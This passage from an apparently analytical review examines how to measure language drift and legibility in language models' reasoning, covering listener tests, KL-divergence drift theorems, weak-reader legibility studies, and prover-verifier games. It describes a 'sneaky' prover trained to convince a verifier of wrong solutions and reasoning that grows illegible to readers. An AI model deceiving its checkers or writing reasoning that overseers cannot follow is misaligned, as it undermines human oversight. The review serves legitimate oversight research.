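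| Human readers | Low for overall accuracy, high for a suspected word on decisive items | About $0.22 per judgement in 2022, plus the work of building items | Best, provided that readers get no feedback and their scores don't guide further training |

These differences favour starting with the frozen listener, because only a machine can affordably check the whole vocabulary. Researchers can give it messages from before and after joint training and calculate its accuracy for each word. A less accurate listener needs more items. One that gets 70% of decisive items right before training needs about 90 judgements per condition to detect a fall to 50%, whereas the same formula gives about 17 for a more accurate listener. This is rarely an obstacle, because each message costs little to test.

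Human readers should come second, and they should read two sets of messages. The first contains decisive items for the words that the frozen listener flagged, and it shows whether those words have changed meaning or were just unfamiliar to the listener. The second is a random sample of all messages. It can reveal only large changes, but without it researchers would never find the ones that the frozen listener misses, such as a private meaning given to a true caption.

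The newly trained listener is most useful as the last test, for messages on which people can only guess, because it can help show whether the information is gone or people just can't read it. It needs to be tested on the same decisive items, because dilution affects its overall accuracy too.

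## Testing language models' free text and reasoning

In a reference game, researchers know which item the speaker meant and how often a random guess would be right. They often know neither for the free text that language models write, such as summaries, notes to other agents or the reasoning before an answer. There may be no record of what the text was supposed to convey, and the reader may be able to do the task without it. A capable reader can also guess the intended meaning of a garbled sentence, so its success can hide changes in word meaning.

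### Giving free text a referent

Researchers can use a fact the text must convey, or an action it must bring about, in place of the missing referent. Suppose one agent reads a log and writes a note to another agent, which must restart one of four servers. The faulty server is the referent, the other three are distractors, and chance accuracy is 25% regardless of the note's length.

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* uses questions to test a small language model's summaries of passages. A frozen question-answering model gets a summary and a question about the original passage, but not the passage itself. The summary's score depends on how closely that model's answer matches the known one.

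For reasoning text, the natural referent is the model's final answer. This only makes sense if the model uses its reasoning to reach that answer, which is not certain. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist William Merrill points out that nothing guarantees that the text is meaningful. Sullivan and Koller tested whether the content of the reasoning matters by replacing a model's reasoning with its reasoning about another question. The original answer became less likely for every model they trained, so the content did matter.

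The test should compare the reader's answer with the speaker's, not with the correct one. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's reasoning to other models after deleting any explicitly stated answer. On a set of medical calculations, GPT-OSS-20B was right 45% of the time with no reasoning text, but only 24% of the time with reasoning from a model less than a tenth of its size. The larger model may have misread the reasoning, or it may have understood it correctly and copied its mistakes. Comparing its answers with the smaller model's can show which happened, but measuring its accuracy alone can't.

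### A baseline without the text

When there is no fixed set of candidates, researchers have to measure the chance level, as in MiniRTS. Here they can measure it by giving the reader the same task without the text.

Suppose a reader answers 60% of questions correctly from general knowledge and 75% after reading a summary. If the summary stopped conveying anything, accuracy would fall by only 15 points. Questions about invented people and places make the test more sensitive, because the reader can't know the answers in advance. Sullivan and Koller achieve something similar by showing the reader the reasoning but not the question. They also include a control in which the reader sees no reasoning.

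A text can help the reader without revealing much about the speaker. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), reading a Llama model's reasoning improved a judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted that model's answers, and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted other models' answers. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the task, and only about six points were specific to the model that wrote the reasoning.

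### Readers of several strengths

Even a weak reader can make sense of damaged text. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* tested its frozen listener on passages without common function words such as "the" and "of", and the listener's accuracy dropped only slightly. Scrambling the words lowered accuracy gradually. Sullivan and Koller describe a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted models to compress text into a form that people couldn't read but that lost little of its meaning for models.

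Giving the same text to readers of different strengths shows how much they have to fill in for themselves. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, cut each one off at various points, and measured how often two much weaker models could finish the problem.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, with 81% of its answers right, but it ranked 11th by how well the weak readers did with its reasoning. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which got 70% right, ranked first. The two weak readers produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.90, and a stronger third reader largely agreed with them. The rankings also changed little when Roytburg and colleagues used only the text before the correct answer first appeared, so the readers weren't simply copying answers.

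A model's text can rank low even if its words have kept their usual meanings. Longer reasoning tended to rank higher, and a concise model may leave out steps that a weak reader can't supply. To check this, researchers can give the same readers equally concise solutions written by people. If the weak reader fails on those too, missing steps are the likely cause. If readers of every strength understand the human solutions but reach the same wrong answer from the model's text, a changed meaning is more likely.

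### Drift as distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The wording of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward.

They define drift as the distance between what people and the model would write. For a question *x*, let *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the probability that a person writes the reasoning *z* and the answer *y*, and let π(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the model's probability of writing the same. Then

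drift = average over questions of Σ *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) ln [*P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / π(*z*, *y* | *x*)],

where the sum covers all possible pairs of reasoning and answer. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows without limit as the model becomes less and less likely to write something that a person might.

They prove three theorems:

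- Rewarding only correct answers sets no limit on drift. A model can earn full reward while writing the reasoning that people would be least likely to write.
- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples, does set a limit. A model that moved too far from the examples would do worse at imitating them.
- For any limit on drift, some model beyond that limit earns a higher reward than every model within it.

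The first theorem, like the earlier result on scrambled words, shows that the reward permits drift, not that training causes it. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

From the third theorem, they conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without some loss of performance. But their definition counts any difference from human writing as drift, including a difference in the answers alone. By the chain rule for KL divergence,

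drift = divergence of the reasoning + average divergence of the answers, given the reasoning.

Suppose that people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and that a model writes the same reasoning as people but gets only 1% of its answers wrong. Its drift is 0.14, even though none of its words have changed meaning. If its error rate falls to 0.01%, its drift rises to 0.60. A model that never made a mistake would have infinite drift, because it would never give an answer that people occasionally give. The best possible model in the proof has infinite drift for the same reason.

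Sullivan and Koller concede that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this would still be language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, a model that answered correctly but kept to human reasoning would have to write mistaken reasoning before its answer. They say that the reasoning could then no longer mean what it originally meant.

However, the model can also write, in ordinary English, correct reasoning that people seldom find, as a mathematician does when solving a problem that others couldn't solve. This increases the divergence because few people would have written that text, but the words keep their meanings. The theorem also doesn't show how much a limit on drift would reduce the reward, and the reduction could be tiny.

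KL divergence can also misrepresent how serious a change is. Suppose that half of all people write "times" in a calculation and half use the "×" sign, while a model uses the sign 99% of the time. This harmless preference adds 1.61 to the drift of every answer that contains one calculation. Now suppose that people describing a red car write "red" 99% of the time and "blue" 1%, and that a model does the reverse. If those descriptions make up only 2% of the text, their divergence of 4.50 adds just 0.09 to the average, so the harmless change counts about 18 times as much as the swapped colours.

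A listener test would give different results for the two cases. Readers would understand either way of writing a multiplication, but in the other case they would pick the wrong car.

### What the experiments measured

Nobody can calculate the probability of everything people might write, so Sullivan and Koller used readers in their experiments. They trained three small models on grade-school maths problems, either with reinforcement learning or by imitating human-written solutions, and ran each combination of model and training method with five random seeds.

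Three other models, all instruction-tuned, then read the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of each piece of reasoning, and at each point guessed the speaker's final answer. The models didn't see the question. A guess counted as right if it matched the speaker's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

The last two columns of the table compare reinforcement learning with imitation, using versions of the models with similar accuracy. A negative number means readers did worse with reasoning from the models trained with reinforcement learning. The siblings are the four other models Sullivan and Koller trained in the same way from the same starting model.

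| Starting model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Difference for outside readers | Difference for siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

(The accuracy before training counts a correct answer even if the model failed to stop after giving it. The accuracies after training are for the best versions.)

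The differences are areas between two curves, so their size depends on the units of the horizontal axis. Each tenth of the reasoning probably counts as one unit, in which case Llama's −0.28 is an average difference of about three points. If the axis instead ran from 0 to 0.9, the largest difference in the study, 0.56 for the siblings of the best Qwen models, would be an average of 62 points. That is implausible because readers can hardly ever guess the answer from the early parts of the reasoning.

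Sullivan and Koller explain the pattern by proposing that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, so it would be expected to drift little. The results fit this explanation but support it only weakly, because Qwen is the only exception among three models and differs from the other two in many ways.

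The comparison isn't a drift score either, because it doesn't compare a model's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. Pal and colleagues did compare reasoning before and after, using two other small models, and got the opposite result. They gave each model's reasoning to five readers and measured how often the readers agreed. After reinforcement learning, agreement rose from 11% to 39% for one model and from 25% to 46% for the other.

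The two studies are compatible, because reasoning can become clearer during reinforcement learning and still be less clear than reasoning from a model that copies human solutions. The models in Pal and colleagues' study had also received more training beforehand. In addition, readers who agree with each other may still misunderstand the speaker.

Changing the order of information can also affect Sullivan and Koller's measure. One of the reinforcement-trained models begins by repeating the numbers from the question, such as how many customers bought one DVD each. A reader who sees the first 60% of this text sees less of the calculation than if the solution had started calculating immediately. That could lower the score even though no word has changed meaning.

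The test can also miss real changes. One question says John takes his new dog to a groomer, who charges $100 and gives him a 30% discount. A reinforcement-trained model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", confusing the dog with the grooming. Sullivan and Koller use this as an example of drift in what words refer to, but a reader who took the sentence literally would still calculate the right answer, $70. To detect the mistake, researchers would have to ask a question whose answer the mistake would change, such as what the $100 paid for.

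### Why a sibling model is a poor substitute

For both Llama and Gemma, siblings followed each other's reasoning less well after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even though they began with the same weights and learned from the same problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the training runs had diverged, and that even a model with the same training might be unable to follow another's reasoning.

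Part of the difference may arise because the models trained by imitation all copied the same human solutions, which made them more alike. The models trained on reward had no common text to copy, so we would expect them to differ more even if their words had kept their ordinary meanings.

Qwen shows the opposite risk. Its siblings understood each other much better after reinforcement learning than after imitation, but other models did about equally well with both. Testing Qwen only with a sibling would have suggested, wrongly, that its reasoning had become easier for other models to read. The siblings may have picked up the same habits, much as ClipCap and CLIP probably relied on shared cues.

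A sibling's success or failure therefore doesn't prove that people would do the same, so researchers still need an independent reader.

### Rewarding a language model through a listener

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* also used its frozen question-answering model to train the speaker. To stop the speaker from simply copying the passage, the reward included a penalty for length:

score = (1 − λ) × quality of the listener's answer − λ × (length of summary / length of passage).

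Without a penalty (λ = 0), the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%. With a strong penalty, the speaker dropped function words, as in a telegram. This happened much less when the penalty was based on how improbable the summary was to the listener, since missing words make a sentence less probable. Neither penalty improved the grammar.

Telegraphic English would count as drift under Sullivan and Koller's definition, but people can usually understand it. The study measured the summaries' length, grammar and similarity to the passage, but didn't test them on a held-out listener or on people. It therefore can't show whether the speaker had also begun to exploit quirks of the listener it trained with. The speaker was small and trained for only 240 steps, which may not have been enough for it to learn to do this.

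An earlier approach used a listener that keeps learning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell the prover's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier of correct solutions when in its "helpful" role, and of incorrect solutions when in its "sneaky" role.

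Co-adaptation is a risk whenever both sides learn, but two features of this game should limit it. The verifier learns from problems with known answers, so the prover can't change its standard of correctness. The sneaky role also makes it harder to establish a private signal for "this solution is correct", because the prover can attach the same signal to an incorrect solution. These features don't remove the risk entirely. With a different reward, the two roles may have developed distinct styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the solution.

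The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training was unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier can be too weak to check the work, or so similar to the prover that the prover can predict its mistakes, though they can't rule out that poor training settings caused these results.

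### Illegible reasoning and faulty deployments

Some reasoning is strange enough to notice without a listener test. Sullivan and Koller quote an excerpt from an evaluation of GPT-5 that includes the line "Ear illusions." *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training runs in which small models reached high accuracy while writing nonsensical tokens, especially when they sampled more randomly.

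But training isn't the only possible cause of illegible text. In 2025, Jose reported that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often wrote illegibly. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note posted on the forum LessWrong, repeats Jose's experiment with the same code but uses a different company to run the model. In both experiments, R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible its reasoning was.

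| | Jose's provider | New provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The new provider's version was more readable and more accurate, so the original provider had probably set up the model badly. Jose replied that the evidence was convincing and that his paper did not adequately support some of its claims. He still thinks a model may benefit somewhat from text that people can't read, and the new experiment doesn't rule that out.

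A faulty deployment could easily produce a false drift score. If researchers test the original model on their own computers and the trained version through an outside provider, any damage caused by deployment will look like an effect of training. They should run both versions the same way and check that each performs as well as expected on a standard task.

GPT-4o's scores are also only ratings of the text, and don't measure whether anyone can use it. Jose mentions feedback that GPT-4o gave some legible reasoning a high illegibility score because it was hard to follow.

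### People as readers of reasoning

Kirchner and colleagues asked people to decide within 45 seconds whether a solution was valid. When they trained a model only to give correct answers, its solutions grew longer, often solved the problem several times, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before training.

The game with the small verifier avoided this loss. After several rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as its solutions from before training, and the prover solved more problems. It remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The result shows that training a model to be clear to a small listener can keep it clear to people. However, these judgments don't measure whether people understood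 every word. Someone with 45 seconds may misjudge a solution simply because it is too long to read in that time.

Pal and colleagues asked 15 researchers in computing and healthcare to rate how clear a model's reasoning was. The kinds of reasoning that led to more agreement between models also got better ratings. But the study compared only four kinds, and the participants didn't have to use the reasoning for anything. Many of them lacked the medical knowledge to do the calculations themselves.

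In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning affects a later one. They took simple maths problems that two models had solved correctly, deleted one earlier sentence at a time from the reasoning, and recorded whether the model then wrote a different later sentence. Eighty people read the intact reasoning and tried to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, when chance was 25%. Even on the questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

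The reasoning was fluent and the arithmetic was easy, so people probably understood each sentence, but they couldn't predict its effect on the model. In one example, removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed a later sentence about the length of a sprint. Even a filler phrase can affect what a model writes next, so this isn't evidence that any of those words had acquired a new meaning.

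Levy and colleagues' task therefore can't replace a comprehension test, in which people would read the reasoning without the question and report the facts it states or the answer it leads to. A model could pass such a test even if people couldn't tell which parts of its reasoning influenced its answer.
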